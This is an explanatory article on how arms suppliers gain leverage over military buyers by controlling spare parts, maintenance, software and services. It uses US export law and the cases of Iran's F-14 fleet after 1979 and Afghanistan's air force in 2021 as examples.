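# Supplier leverage over military buyers through spare parts, maintenance, software and remote disablement

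## What a military buyer still needs after delivery

Supplier leverage over military buyers is a government's or company's ability to change an armed force's conduct by controlling what the force needs to keep its equipment working. The supplier is either the government that licenses a military product or the company that makes or runs it, and the two can want different things. The buyer is the armed force or defence ministry that uses the product. Sustainment is everything that keeps equipment working after delivery, including parts, repair, software, data and training. A cutoff is a supplier's decision to stop or restrict sustainment.

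Sustainment lasts for decades because weapons stay in service that long. A fighter aircraft commonly serves for thirty years or more, and many of its components will not last that long. Engines need overhauling after a set number of running hours, and the explosive cartridges in an ejection seat expire whether or not the aircraft flies. Threat data also goes out of date. If an adversary fields a new radar, a warning receiver that lacks the radar's signature may fail to recognise it. A ministry that buys a squadron is therefore also choosing a supplier for decades. Switching later is usually difficult because parts for one type of aircraft rarely fit another and the manufacturer often keeps the drawings and source code.

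### The five channels

Spare parts are the most familiar source of supplier leverage. The United States stopped supplying them to Iran after the 1979 revolution. A buyer can stockpile parts, so a cutoff hurts only as its stocks run out.

The buyer's second need is technicians. The manufacturer's engineers often do work that the buyer's crews cannot, such as overhauling an engine or tracing an obscure electrical fault. They can leave within days, and replacing their expertise takes years, though a determined buyer can learn a good deal of it.

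Software and data are a third channel, which has grown as weapons have come to depend on code. The F-35 fighter, for instance, loads mission data files that let it recognise the radars and aircraft of a particular region. Without updates, the equipment still runs but becomes less effective as threats change.

Radios, friend-or-foe transponders and military satellite-navigation receivers use secret numbers called cryptographic keys to scramble or authenticate their signals. Armed forces change keys on a schedule so that a captured key soon loses its value. A buyer that does not receive the next set can no longer use its radios to communicate securely with anyone who has switched to the new keys.

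Unlike the other four, live services such as satellite links cannot be stockpiled. The supplier provides them continuously and can cut them off within minutes.

American sales paperwork treats several of these as separate purchases. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) is the Pentagon body that administers arms sales between governments. A 2012 version of its *Instructions for Preparing a Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA)* gives one code letter to the sale of an aircraft system and others to spares, maintenance, communications security, publications, training, modifications and "systems sustainment support". The aircraft is one purchase among many, and the buyer needs a willing seller for each later one.

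### The legal power to withhold

How easily a government can interrupt these flows depends on its export law. The United States is the world's largest arms exporter and publishes its terms, so its rules are the natural ones to examine.

American weapons reach foreign buyers by two routes. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer contracts with the manufacturer, which needs an export licence from the State Department. In a Foreign Military Sale, the buyer signs a Letter of Offer and Acceptance with the US government, which supplies the goods from its own stocks or buys them from industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025), the agency handling the sale works out the price, schedule and payment plan, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency reviews and countersigns the letter, and the buyer accepts it and pays a deposit. The letter comes with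 standard terms.

On the commercial route, permission to export an aircraft does not include permission to maintain it. *Purpose and Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires exporters to get State Department approval before sending any defence article abroad or providing any defence service, unless an exemption applies. Controlled articles include complete systems, parts, components and technical data. (The Commerce Department controls other items under separate export rules.) *Defense service*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines the term to include helping foreigners with repair, maintenance, modification or operation, whether in the United States or abroad. An engineer in Texas who talks a foreign mechanic through a repair by telephone may well be providing a defence service.

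The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for training and military service* lets a supplier teach a foreign crew the basic operation and maintenance of lawfully exported equipment without a separate technical assistance agreement. The exemption excludes intermediate and depot-level maintenance, which is roughly the workshop repair of removed components and the full overhaul. The US government therefore keeps tighter control over training a buyer's crews to rebuild an aircraft's engine than over training them to prepare the aircraft for its next flight.

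Under the U.S. Code, every munitions export licence must state that the Secretary of State may revoke, suspend or amend it without prior notice whenever the Secretary thinks that advisable. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

For sales between governments, Congress added a parallel requirement in 1976. Each contract must let the United States cancel it or suspend its execution at any time "under unusual or compelling circumstances if the national interest so requires". Clause 1.5 of DSCA's current *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* implements this requirement but says "unusual and compelling", which is slightly narrower on its face. It is hard to see how a buyer could use the difference, because under the same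 terms US law governs the letter and the two governments must settle disagreements by consultation, without recourse to any international tribunal or third party.

The clause applies only before goods are delivered or services performed, so it covers a spare engine the buyer ordered last month but not an aircraft already on the buyer's runway. Stopping the delivered aircraft would take remote disablement, the ability to halt or limit equipment from a distance, and whether a supplier has that ability depends more on engineering than on contract law. Title normally passes to the buyer at the manufacturer's loading facility, or at a US depot if the goods come from government stocks. A buyer can therefore own parts that it cannot lawfully take home if the United States withdraws the export licence before shipment. The buyer is responsible for that licence unless the US government exports the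 goods itself, and the United States accepts no liability for withdrawing it.

If Washington invokes clause 1.5 to suspend the letter, it must cover its suppliers' termination costs. The statute authorises money for those costs and for refunds to the buyer. But under the clause, merely ceasing deliveries does not count as suspending the letter. On a plain reading, Washington can therefore let shipments stop without formally invoking the clause and taking on the duty to pay.

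The standard terms also restrict the obvious ways around a cutoff. The buyer promises not to transfer the equipment or its components to anyone else, or to modify or replicate them, without US consent. A friendly air force that bought the same aircraft on the same terms would break its own agreement by sharing its spares without that consent. A government that has already lost its supply may not worry much about a breach, but friendly governments have more reason to worry because they could still lose theirs.

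### Why this differs from inspection

The same letters give Washington a right to inspect, which is easily confused with the power to withhold. Under DSCA's terms, the buyer must accept scheduled inspections and physical inventories, open its records to US personnel, and use the equipment only for listed purposes, such as internal security, legitimate self-defence and collective measures under the United Nations. The monitoring programme is meant to provide what the U.S. Code calls "reasonable assurance" that recipients keep to those conditions.

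An inspector may find that a buyer has broken the conditions of use, which can lead to suspended deliveries or terminated contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*. These penalties hurt because the buyer still needs something, so inspection gives a supplier little leverage over a weapon that needs no further support from anyone. A supplier that provides continuing support can withhold it without knowing how the weapon has been used. The legal test for suspending a sale is the US national interest, and no finding of misuse is required, so Washington could stop a shipment of engine parts the morning after a coup without knowing what the aircraft had been doing.

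Farrell and Newman (2019) made a similar distinction in *Weaponised interdependence*, their study of global finance and the internet. Economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because businesses save money by connecting where others already have. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state that can do one cannot always do the other. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both, since nearly all major banks had come to rely on a single cooperative, SWIFT. In internet communications, Washington could oblige companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off another country. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and the legal institutions to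 use it.

For arms, the United States has built both kinds of power. It can watch buyers through end-use monitoring and cut them off through its licence and suspension powers. But the theory only partly fits military supply. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which one state relies on another for a good and has no substitute supplier. A ministry waiting for a gearbox is dependent in this bilateral sense. The network account better fits a satellite constellation or a shared software system, because many armed forces rely on the same node. Farrell and Newman also exclude commodities that many sellers offer and that need no network infrastructure, and a fair amount of what an army consumes, such as fuel and tyres, fits that description.

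### Damage and leverage

The economist Albert O. Hirschman described how states gain leverage from trade dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As Barry Eichengreen recounts on interest.co.nz, Hirschman's "influence effect" arises when a dominant state structures its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself, which lets it extract concessions by threatening to disrupt. More recently, *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models different types of economic threat as forms of coercion. Military sustainment looks like a strong case of Hirschman's asymmetry, because a halted order costs the manufacturer some revenue but may ground the buyer's squadron.

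Grounding a squadron damages the buyer, but the supplier has leverage only if it can change the buyer's conduct by threatening a cutoff or offering to end one. To do that, it must state a demand, make a threat the buyer believes, and credibly promise that supply will continue or resume if the buyer gives way. The promise matters as much as the threat, as a simple calculation shows, although discussions of arms dependence tend to focus on the threat.

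Let L be the loss that the buyer expects from a cutoff and C the cost to it of doing what the supplier asks. Let p be the chance of a cutoff if the buyer refuses, and q the chance of a cutoff even if it complies. A buyer that weighs only these things will comply when

(p − q) × L > C

If, to use invented numbers, L is 100, C is 40, p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, the left side is 70 and the buyer gives way. If the buyer distrusts the supplier and puts q at 0.6, the left side falls to 20 and the buyer refuses, although the threatened damage is unchanged. When p equals q, no amount of damage produces any leverage. The same reasoning holds after a cutoff has begun, with p and q read as the chances that it continues. Real ministries do not calculate like this, and national pride can push C well above its material cost, but the same comparison still applies.

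Five questions about each channel help to fill in the terms:

- How soon does it hurt? The time to effect is how long after a cutoff the buyer loses useful capability. It can be minutes for a satellite link and years for parts if the warehouses are full. A long delay gives the buyer time to adapt, and gives the supplier's government time to change its mind.
- How easily can the buyer find a substitute, from its stocks, its own factories or another supplier? Good substitutes shrink L. The search for them can begin well before any cutoff: Farrell and Newman cite Germany's attempt, in the early twentieth century, to develop wireless technology in response to Britain's hold on submarine telegraph cables.
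- Who can order the cutoff? A company's promise to keep supplying is worth little if its government can revoke the export licence overnight. A government's threat is weaker if only the company can carry it out and the company would rather not.
- What does the cutoff cost the supplier? Termination payments and lost sales are the visible part. Other customers will also be watching, and some of them may buy elsewhere next time. The higher the price, the less the buyer will believe the threat, which lowers p.
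- What does the supplier want the buyer to do? Calling off a single operation is cheap compared with abandoning a war, and C varies accordingly. Sometimes the supplier wants nothing at all except for a hostile air force to decay, and in that case a cutoff can succeed completely without producing any leverage.

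## Spare parts and the cutoff of Iran after 1979

When a supplier stops sending spare parts, each of the buyer's aircraft can keep flying until a part breaks that the buyer cannot replace. How fast the fleet shrinks depends on how much it flies, how long its parts last and how many spares the buyer has in stock. A small model shows how these factors combine, and it can be tested on Iran, which lost its American supply in 1979 and 1980.

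### How a fleet runs down

A hypothetical air force has 60 aircraft, each flying 100 hours a year. It has 10 spares of a critical part that lasts 500 flying hours on average. The fleet flies 6,000 hours a year, so 12 of these parts fail each year and the spares last about ten months.

After that, mechanics can fix one aircraft only by taking the part out of another. This is cannibalisation, and if it works perfectly, each failure takes exactly one aircraft out of service. Let A0 be the number of aircraft flying when the spares run out, H the hours each one flies in a year, and M the average life of the part in hours. After t years without spares, the number still flying is

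A(t) = A0 × exp(−(H/M) × t)

Here H/M is 0.2, so the fleet halves in about 3.5 years. Of the original 60 aircraft, 22 are still flying after five years and 8 after ten. The decline slows because a smaller fleet flies fewer hours and breaks fewer parts. If commanders instead fly each remaining aircraft more to keep the total at 6,000 hours a year, they lose 12 aircraft every year and have none left after five years.

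Flying less makes the spares and the fleet last longer. At 50 hours a year per aircraft, the spares last 20 months, and the fleet then takes about seven years to halve. But the total flying time stays the same. The air force has 70 working parts, 60 fitted and 10 in store, and each lasts 500 flying hours on average, which gives 35,000 hours at any rate of flying. If war raises the rate to 300 hours a year per aircraft, the spares last little more than three months, and the fleet then halves every 14 months.

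A real fighter has thousands of parts, but the scarcest one determines how fast the fleet shrinks. Suppose a second part lasts 2,000 hours. Mechanics can take a working one from each aircraft already grounded for lack of the 500-hour part, so the air force never runs short of it, and the fleet still halves in 3.5 years. (Without such swaps, each failure would ground a different aircraft and the fleet would halve in about 2.8 years.) A supplier can therefore achieve most of the effect of a full cutoff by withholding a single part that the buyer cannot get elsewhere.

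By the same arithmetic, if smugglers or local workshops provide s of the scarce parts each year, the fleet stops shrinking at s × M/H aircraft, when it breaks only s parts a year. Four parts a year would keep 20 aircraft flying indefinitely.

In practice, cannibalisation makes mechanics do the job twice, once on each aircraft, and they can damage the part in the process. Idle aircraft also deteriorate, so an air force cannot save its flying hours for ever by keeping them on the ground.

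### What the Shah bought, and how the supply stopped

Iran under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi was the only foreign customer for the F-14 Tomcat, an interceptor Grumman had designed for the US Navy. The Shah wanted it to stop Soviet MiG-25s from flying over Iran. According to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, Iran ordered 30 in January 1974 and later raised the order to 80, with 714 long-range Phoenix air-to-air missiles and enough spare parts and replacement engines for ten years. The United States delivered 79 of the aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* puts the missile order at 633, of which 284 had arrived by late 1978, and the price of aircraft and missiles at $2 billion. Iran also flew many older American F-4s and F-5s.

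After the revolution of February 1979, Iran itself began the break with its Western arms suppliers. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini slashed arms spending and suspended or cancelled many contracts with the United States, France and Britain, according to the CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1984). Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) reports that the new government also discussed selling the F-14s back. After Iranian students seized the American embassy and its staff that November, the United States and other Western suppliers embargoed most of the arms still on order. President Jimmy Carter added a trade embargo in April 1980. Most other Western allies and Japan took similar action in May and June, Pinder reported in *Iran forces crippled by embargo on spares*, published two days after Iraq's full-scale invasion began that September.

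By then Iran had also lost many of the people who knew the aircraft. American technicians left after the revolution, much as foreign contractors later left Afghanistan's air force. Pilots told Smithsonian magazine that many Iranian technicians went with them, and that the new regime jailed or killed some of those who stayed. According to the same article, 27 F-14 pilots left Iran in 1979, including all but two of the original group.

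Mechanics were already stripping F-14s for parts by May 1980, according to the CIA's *Iran* (1980). This was surprisingly soon, since the air force had bought ten years of spares. It may be partly because Iran had not received everything it ordered. In October 1980 American warehouses still held aircraft parts and other equipment from the Shah's orders, worth $150 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Offering Arms for Hostages*. The CIA's analysts blamed the decline on the purge of pilots, a drastic cut in training and inadequate maintenance, as well as on parts. The F-14 force had been immature even before the revolution. Fewer than 100 pilots had trained on the aircraft, and only three of them had completed the whole combat course.

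Iran was meanwhile rationing its flying, which is the best course under the model. CIA analysts estimated F-4 and F-5 activity at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the pre-revolution level, partly because commanders feared using up their American spares. The analysts also warned that the F-14's sophisticated systems would develop faults from lack of use, and forecast that few if any F-14s would be airworthy after 1980.

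The forecast was wrong. Within a few days of the first clashes with Iraq, a dozen or so F-14s were back in service and patrolling the border, Smithsonian magazine reports. The regime released at least one F-14 pilot from detention when the war began, and other purged pilots returned as instructors. It seems that much of the early decline came from disorder that Iran could reverse once it had a reason to, and that the analysts had projected it forward as if the aircraft were wearing out.

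### Missing parts, missing people and combat losses

The fullest figures come from the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984), which compares the start of the war with the summer of 1984.

| Aircraft | Operational, Sept 1980 | Operational, July 1984 | Lost in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-14 | 30 of 76 | 15 of 70 | 6 |
| F-4 | 98 of 195 | 35 of 80 | 100 |
| F-5 | 105 of 175 | 20 of 80 | 90 |
| All three | 233 of 446 | 70 of 230 | 196 |

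These figures are estimates, and the losses do not quite match the change in the fleet, because 446 aircraft less 196 would leave 250, not 230. The analysts thought their F-4 and F-5 figures were probably accurate to within about 10 aircraft, and elsewhere in the assessment they estimated that 10 to 15 F-14s were operational.

F-14 readiness fell from 40 per cent to between 14 and 21 per cent. Iran had lost only six F-14s, so combat explains little of the decline. Most of it came from aircraft that Iran still owned but could not use. The number of operational aircraft fell from 30 to between 10 and 15 in just under four years, which is equivalent to halving every 2.4 to 3.8 years. The illustrative fleet's halving time falls in this range by coincidence, and two data points cannot show that the decline was exponential. However, the model does predict that a cutoff would take years to have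 its effect.

Iran lost about 100 F-4s, slightly more than the CIA thought were operational when the war began, yet 35 were still operational in 1984. Unless the estimates are badly off, mechanics must have returned a few dozen grounded F-4s to service during the war. Combat losses of both older types were large enough to account for the whole fall in their operational numbers. The cutoff still mattered because it kept Iran from repairing its remaining aircraft or buying new American ones. Potential deals for fighters from Libya and China fell through.

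The effects of the purges are harder to separate from those of the parts shortage. The CIA estimated that the regime removed more than a third of the Shah's 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war and that at least another third died in its first two years, leaving fewer than 150. That was still more than one pilot per operational aircraft, so the purges probably reduced what the aircraft could accomplish more than how many could take off.

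Some 120 foreigners, including Filipinos and Koreans, were doing or supervising difficult aircraft maintenance. Some Iranian technicians sabotaged aircraft, causing one F-5 to crash and several F-14s to make emergency landings. The analysts attributed the sabotage largely to rivalry with the pilots. Smithsonian magazine blames the F-14's decline on heavy flying and a lack of qualified maintainers, rejecting the common view that spare parts were the cause. It also gives much higher numbers of operational F-14s, with 40 in 1984 and 25 in 1986.

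Both counts are uncertain. The magazine relied heavily on Iranian veterans, who have reason to remember their force as strong. American analysts relied partly on satellite images. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) estimated that 14 to 20 F-14s were operational at the end of 1983, but it counted aircraft hidden in shelters as out of service because analysts saw no activity around them, so it may have missed some working ones. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, told Michigan Public that Iran kept 20 to 30 F-14s in service during the war.

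Iran's transport aircraft offer a rough check on the argument about maintainers. They belonged to the same purged air force under the same embargo, yet the CIA study found most of them still serviceable, including 12 Boeing 747s and eight Boeing 707s. Iran bought parts for its 707s and 747s on the civilian market by switching the aircraft from military to civil registration. This suggests that access to parts mattered a great deal. But the comparison is loose because a transport is easier to maintain than a swing-wing fighter and Iran lost far fewer transports in combat.

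Weapons ran short too, and in this case the scarcest component did limit their use. In 1984 few of Iran's roughly 100 remaining Phoenix missiles worked. Iran was short of the coolant they needed, and its technicians could not repair faulty firing and guidance units. According to Smithsonian magazine, Iran could not use the Phoenix at all in 1986 because it lacked thermal batteries, the small single-use power sources inside each missile. By then, even an airworthy F-14 could be unable to fire the missile that had been the main reason for buying the aircraft.

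### Where Iran found parts

Iran first kept its aircraft flying by cannibalising others for parts. Nadimi said that it turned many of its F-14s into "hangar queens", which were stripped to keep 20 or 30 others in service. In the second half of 1983 the number of operational aircraft rose slightly. This surprised the CIA's imagery analysts, who guessed that Iran had organised its cannibalisation better or was flying aircraft with some systems broken. But by September 1984 Iran had used nearly all the parts from the stripped aircraft, which were left scattered around its airfields.

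Iran received at least $6.5 billion worth of arms and ammunition in about five years, and virtually all major Western governments approved or ignored sales by their manufacturers despite American objections, according to the CIA's *Iran* (1986). Most of this was equipment for an infantry war. Israel supplied parts for American-made aircraft, and Italy for Chinook helicopters. Tyres and seats were easy to find, but radar, engine and flight-control components were among the scarcest parts. F-14 parts were almost impossible to obtain because only the United States had them, whereas F-4s and F-5s served in many air forces, so their parts could leak from many places.

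Iran lost money trying to get around the embargo. Brokers took large deposits for weapons they did not have, sometimes intending to disappear with the money. CIA analysts believed that Iran had lost at least several hundred million dollars to such deals by the end of 1982.

Theft from the US Navy was one way for Iran to get F-14 parts. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people in an investigation into parts allegedly stolen from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and sent to Iran. An Iranian-born American pleaded guilty to attempted smuggling in 1998 and received a five-year sentence, and more arrests followed. When the Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them cut up instead of storing them in the desert, so that no parts could reach Iran.

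Iran struggled at first to make its own spare parts. In early January 1981 its prime minister said that the country made enough parts for its aircraft and tanks to support the war without outside help, according to the *Iran Hostage Crisis Chronology of Events January 1-25, 1981*. More than three years later, the state aircraft company was still having little success making engine parts for the F-4, with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians. Iran did better over the following decades. It fitted some F-14s with domestic radar equipment and says that it integrated its own Fakour-90 missile, based on the Phoenix. *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (TWZ, 2026) describes the results of these weapons programmes as very mixed.

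### The last F-14s

If the wartime rate of decline had continued, Iran would have been down to a single flyable F-14 in the 1990s. It was still flying F-14s in 2023, when one joined the escort for President Vladimir Putin's aircraft. The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026) cites a 2018 estimate of about two dozen ready for combat and 16 more partly ready, and a 2019 survey that also found 24 in service. Other estimates were lower, down to a handful. Even the lowest exceed what that rate of decline would have left, which suggests that smuggling, local manufacture and lighter peacetime flying had brought the fleet nearly to the point where new parts matched failures.

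Iran's surviving F-14s became less useful each year, and their radars often failed. Iran used partially mission-capable F-14s, which could perform only some of their assigned missions, mainly for training. Ward Carroll, a retired US Navy officer who flew in F-14s, told Michigan Public that the type would have no chance against current fighters.

Israeli strikes in June 2025 hit at least five F-14s, at least two of which had stood unused for some time. The military analyst Tom Cooper believes that about 10 were operational when the next war began in February 2026. Forty-six years of embargo had by then reduced the fleet to perhaps an eighth of its original size. On 8 March Israel announced that it had struck F-14s at Isfahan, their main base. TWZ compared satellite images from before and after the strike and judged that it had destroyed two F-14s, more likely three. The Space Review counts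 at least eight destroyed in the imagery, but also reports Cooper's view that some were wooden decoys. In late March it was still unclear whether any flyable F-14 had survived.

### What Washington got for parts

The cutoff did real but gradual damage. Two episodes give fairly direct evidence of whether the United States could turn that damage into concessions, because each time Washington offered Iran military supplies in return for the release of hostages.

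The earlier one began within days of the Iraqi invasion. An Iranian middleman who had worked on the original F-14 sale approached the campaign of John Anderson, an independent candidate for president. Anderson's policy director later described in the Los Angeles Times how he and a colleague passed the approach to the State Department. To prove he spoke for Tehran, the middleman produced a long computer print-out of part numbers, mostly for F-4s and F-14s. Iran also wanted Phoenix missiles. It proposed to fly the 52 American hostages to Pakistan or another agreed place and collect a planeload of the most urgent supplies there. It offered to free the senior diplomat, Bruce Laingen, beforehand as a sign of good faith.

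Carter approved a broadly similar offer in mid-October: Iran could have the $150 million in parts and equipment that the Shah had ordered if the hostages came home safely. Iran never acknowledged the offer. It freed the hostages on 20 January 1981 under an Algerian-mediated agreement that centred on unfreezing Iranian assets. The need for parts may have made Iran more willing to settle, but it was one pressure among several, including the asset freeze, the war with Iraq and the wide diplomatic campaign that The Iran Primer describes.

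Supplier leverage depends partly on the buyer's belief that giving way will restore supply. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* recounts that when an Iranian agent asked Grumman for F-14 parts in 1981, the US government refused the company a licence. Carter's offer had lapsed with his presidency, and the United States had other disputes with Iran. From Iran's perspective, however, it had released the hostages and still not received the parts.

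The later episode was the Iran-Contra affair of 1985 and 1986. President Ronald Reagan's administration publicly opposed arming Iran but secretly sold it weapons, hoping to free several Americans held by militants in Lebanon with ties to Iran. White House aides diverted some of the profits to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, which gave the affair its name. In August and September 1985, Israel delivered about 500 TOW anti-tank missiles with American approval, and the kidnappers released one hostage, Benjamin Weir. In November, Iran rejected a shipment of 18 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles as unsuitable. Iran received another 1,000 TOWs in February 1986, but the kidnappers released no one in return.

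Spare parts then became the main goods traded for hostages. Iran had bought HAWK batteries from the United States under the Shah and needed components to keep them working against Iraqi air raids. In May 1986 Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, flew to Tehran with a first load of parts. He expected the release of all the remaining American hostages but left without any. In July the kidnappers released Lawrence Jenco, and the United States then sent more HAWK parts. A final 500 TOW missiles went to Iran at the end of October, and David Jacobsen was released a few days later. A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings on 3 November.

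The United States had recovered three hostages in exchange for about 2,000 TOWs and a large consignment of HAWK parts, but kidnappers in Lebanon seized three more Americans in September and October 1986. Washington had shown that it would trade arms for hostages, and by selling in instalments it gave Iran a reason to keep some hostages back for the next one. Iran also did not fully control the hostages' release. As the Los Angeles Times account pointed out, the captors wanted fellow militants freed from prison in Kuwait, and it was unclear whether they cared about Iran's arms supply. The embargo had made American parts valuable enough to trade, but the hostages gave Tehran leverage over Washington.

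### Did Iran change course?

There is little sign that the cutoff won the United States concessions from Iran on major issues. Iran fought on until 1988, and the shortages mostly changed how it fought. After losing more aircraft in early 1984, its air commander halted missions inside Iraq. That summer Tehran quickly accepted a UN-sponsored truce on attacks against cities, which CIA analysts took as further evidence that it wanted to save its remaining aircraft. The shortages did restrain Iran, but it was responding to its own weakness rather than conceding a point to the United States in the hope of getting parts.

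In August 1986 the CIA estimated that Iran might have as few as 50 operational fighter aircraft and could not effectively defend its economic facilities against Iraqi air raids. On the ground, Iran relied on infantry and artillery, and North Korea and China could supply most of what it needed for them. The CIA expected Iran to find enough weapons to continue this kind of war, and doubted that American efforts to curb arms sales would weaken it much unless Iraq fought better.

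The Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier, also imposed an embargo on Iraq when the Iran-Iraq War began. Iraq turned to Eastern Europe, China and France for weapons, and Moscow resumed deliveries after six months. The CIA judged that Moscow had concluded the embargo was counterproductive. Washington had less to lose by maintaining its own embargo, since its relationship with Iran had already collapsed.

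One war cannot show how cutoffs usually turn out, which requires statistical studies, and American aims changed over time. In 1980 Washington wanted its hostages back, but for most of the following decades it wanted to keep a hostile air force weak, and the embargo served that purpose whether or not Iran gave way. The embargo also pushed Iran towards weapons that depended less on foreign suppliers. Nadimi credits the "self-sufficiency jihad", the campaign to copy and manufacture American components, with helping to spur Iran's ballistic missile and drone programmes. As Iran came to rely on those weapons and stopped expecting American parts, Washington had less to threaten it with.

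## Maintenance by the supplier's own technicians

Spare parts are useful only if the buyer's mechanics can find the fault and fit the parts. Iran lost its American technicians and its American parts within about a year, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate. Afghanistan shows the effect of losing technicians more clearly, because the United States planned to keep sending parts when it withdrew its maintenance contractors in 2021. Saudi Arabia's air force relied on British technicians during its war in Yemen, and Britain chose not to withdraw them.

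### From the flight line to the depot

Air forces usually divide maintenance into three levels. On the flight line, ground crews inspect aircraft before and after each flight, top up fuel and oil, and replace faulty components. In the workshop, more specialised mechanics repair the removed components. At the depot, which may be the manufacturer's own plant, engineers overhaul whole engines and airframes.

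Buyers commonly do flight-line maintenance themselves and leave depot work to contractors. A depot needs costly test equipment, the manufacturer's technical data and a steady flow of work, which an air force with four transport aircraft cannot provide. Rich countries also contract out a good deal of maintenance. Britain relies partly on BAE Systems, which assembles its Typhoon fighters, to keep them available, according to DE&S, the British defence procurement agency. The Pentagon expected that the Afghan air force, like any modern air force, would always need contractors for tasks such as engine overhaul and supply-chain management, according to *Afghan Air Forces* (2022) by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog over spending there. SIGAR staff called this comparison faulty in *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), because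 American forces rely on American contractors while the Afghans relied on foreign ones.

The time to effect depends on the level the buyer has lost. Every flight needs flight-line work, so losing those crews stops a fleet within days. Losing the workshop or depot takes longer. Suppose that each aircraft needs a major inspection every N flying hours and flies h hours a month, and that the inspections fall due at evenly spaced times across the fleet. If nobody can carry them out, the share of the fleet still within its limits after t months is

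1 − (h × t)/N

If each aircraft flies 40 hours a month and needs an inspection every 400 hours (both invented figures), a tenth of the fleet is grounded each month and the last aircraft stops after ten months. The decline is steady, whereas in a parts shortage it slows, because each aircraft has its own deadline and taking parts from another aircraft does not replace an overdue inspection. Commanders can let every aircraft run 25 per cent over its limit, which postpones the first grounding by two and a half months but risks failures in flight.

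### Why skill is hard to stockpile

Mechanics are harder to keep in reserve than spare parts because they may resign, forget the work or die, and replacements take a long time to train. An Afghan recruit had to learn English, then take 600 hours of basic instruction in Slovakia or the United Arab Emirates, then work in a unit for 18 to 24 months before qualifying for the intermediate course. The contractors who taught the basic course had modelled it on programmes that take about 900 hours, and both they and their students worried that 600 hours was not enough. By May 2020 the training programmes had produced 151 aircraft mechanics.

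Much of a mechanic's skill applies to only one type of aircraft. Mechanics in the Special Mission Wing, which flew Afghanistan's special forces, knew the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter. The wing's leaders expected them to need about six years to switch to the American UH-60 Black Hawk. Skills also fade without practice. Stars and Stripes' *Afghan air force won’t be combat effective 'within months' if advisers leave* quotes an inspector general's finding that the basic skills of aircrews and mechanics had declined, partly because of lost training time.

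Contractors can slow the transfer of skill to local technicians by doing the repairs themselves. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did 80 per cent of the maintenance on Afghan aircraft and Afghans 20 per cent, the reverse of the coalition's goal. The contracts had no timetable for handing over the work, according to Air Force Times' *Afghan Air Force must start maintaining its own aircraft, report says* (2018). Commanders needed aircraft for combat, so contractors focused on repairs and had less time to teach.

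Staff numbers can overstate a force's ability to maintain its own aircraft. The Afghan payroll system listed 1,538 people in aircraft maintenance posts in 2019, but about 1,100 of them were uncertified or on the list only for accounting reasons. Officials of the coalition command that trained the air force said some held the posts only for the pay.

### Afghanistan in 2021

American procurement decisions had deepened the dependence. Afghan mechanics did nearly all the work on the Mi-17, and in 2017 the training command thought they could take over the rest by 2019. But the United States was replacing the Mi-17 with the more complex Black Hawk because of Russia's annexation of Crimea and the difficulty of getting Russian parts. The change pushed the date for a self-sufficient air force back to at least 2030.

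The table shows the contractors' share of the work in March 2020 and the number of contracted mechanics in the country during the withdrawal. The second figure comes from SIGAR's July quarterly report (SIGAR, 2021).

| Aircraft | Contractors' share of maintenance, March 2020 | Contracted mechanics, April 2021 | Contracted mechanics, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi-17 helicopter | 5% | no figure | 66 |
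| C-208 and AC-208 light aircraft | 60% | 41 | 12 |
| A-29 light attack aircraft | 70% or more | 39 | 3 |
| MD-530 light helicopter | 70% or more | 106 | 26 |
| C-130 transport | 70% or more | 25 | 4 |
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | 70% or more | 198 | 56 |
| Total without the Mi-17 | | 409 | 101 |

Contractors probably did 100 per cent of the maintenance on the Afghan air force's Black Hawks and C-130s, the figure that the inspector general, John Sopko, gave in a statement reported by Task & Purpose. Afghan forces as a whole relied on some 18,000 contractors for work ranging from buying fuel and bullets to running the payroll, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021).

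Kabul had notice that the contractors would leave. According to SIGAR's *High Risk List 2021* (2021), the United States promised the Taliban in February 2020 that it would withdraw its troops, trainers, advisers and contractors within 14 months. In January 2021 the training command judged that no Afghan aircraft type could stay effective in combat for more than a few months without contractors. How long each lasted would depend on the stock of parts, the skill of its Afghan mechanics and the timing of the contractors' departure. In April President Joe Biden set a September deadline for withdrawing the troops. SIGAR (2021) told Congress that month that the head of US Central Command had said the defence contractors would leave too, although senior officers considered them vital to keeping Afghan equipment working.

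Three quarters of the contracted mechanics had left by June. Readiness fell for five of the seven aircraft types. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June. For the AC-208, an armed light aircraft, it fell from 93 to 63 per cent.

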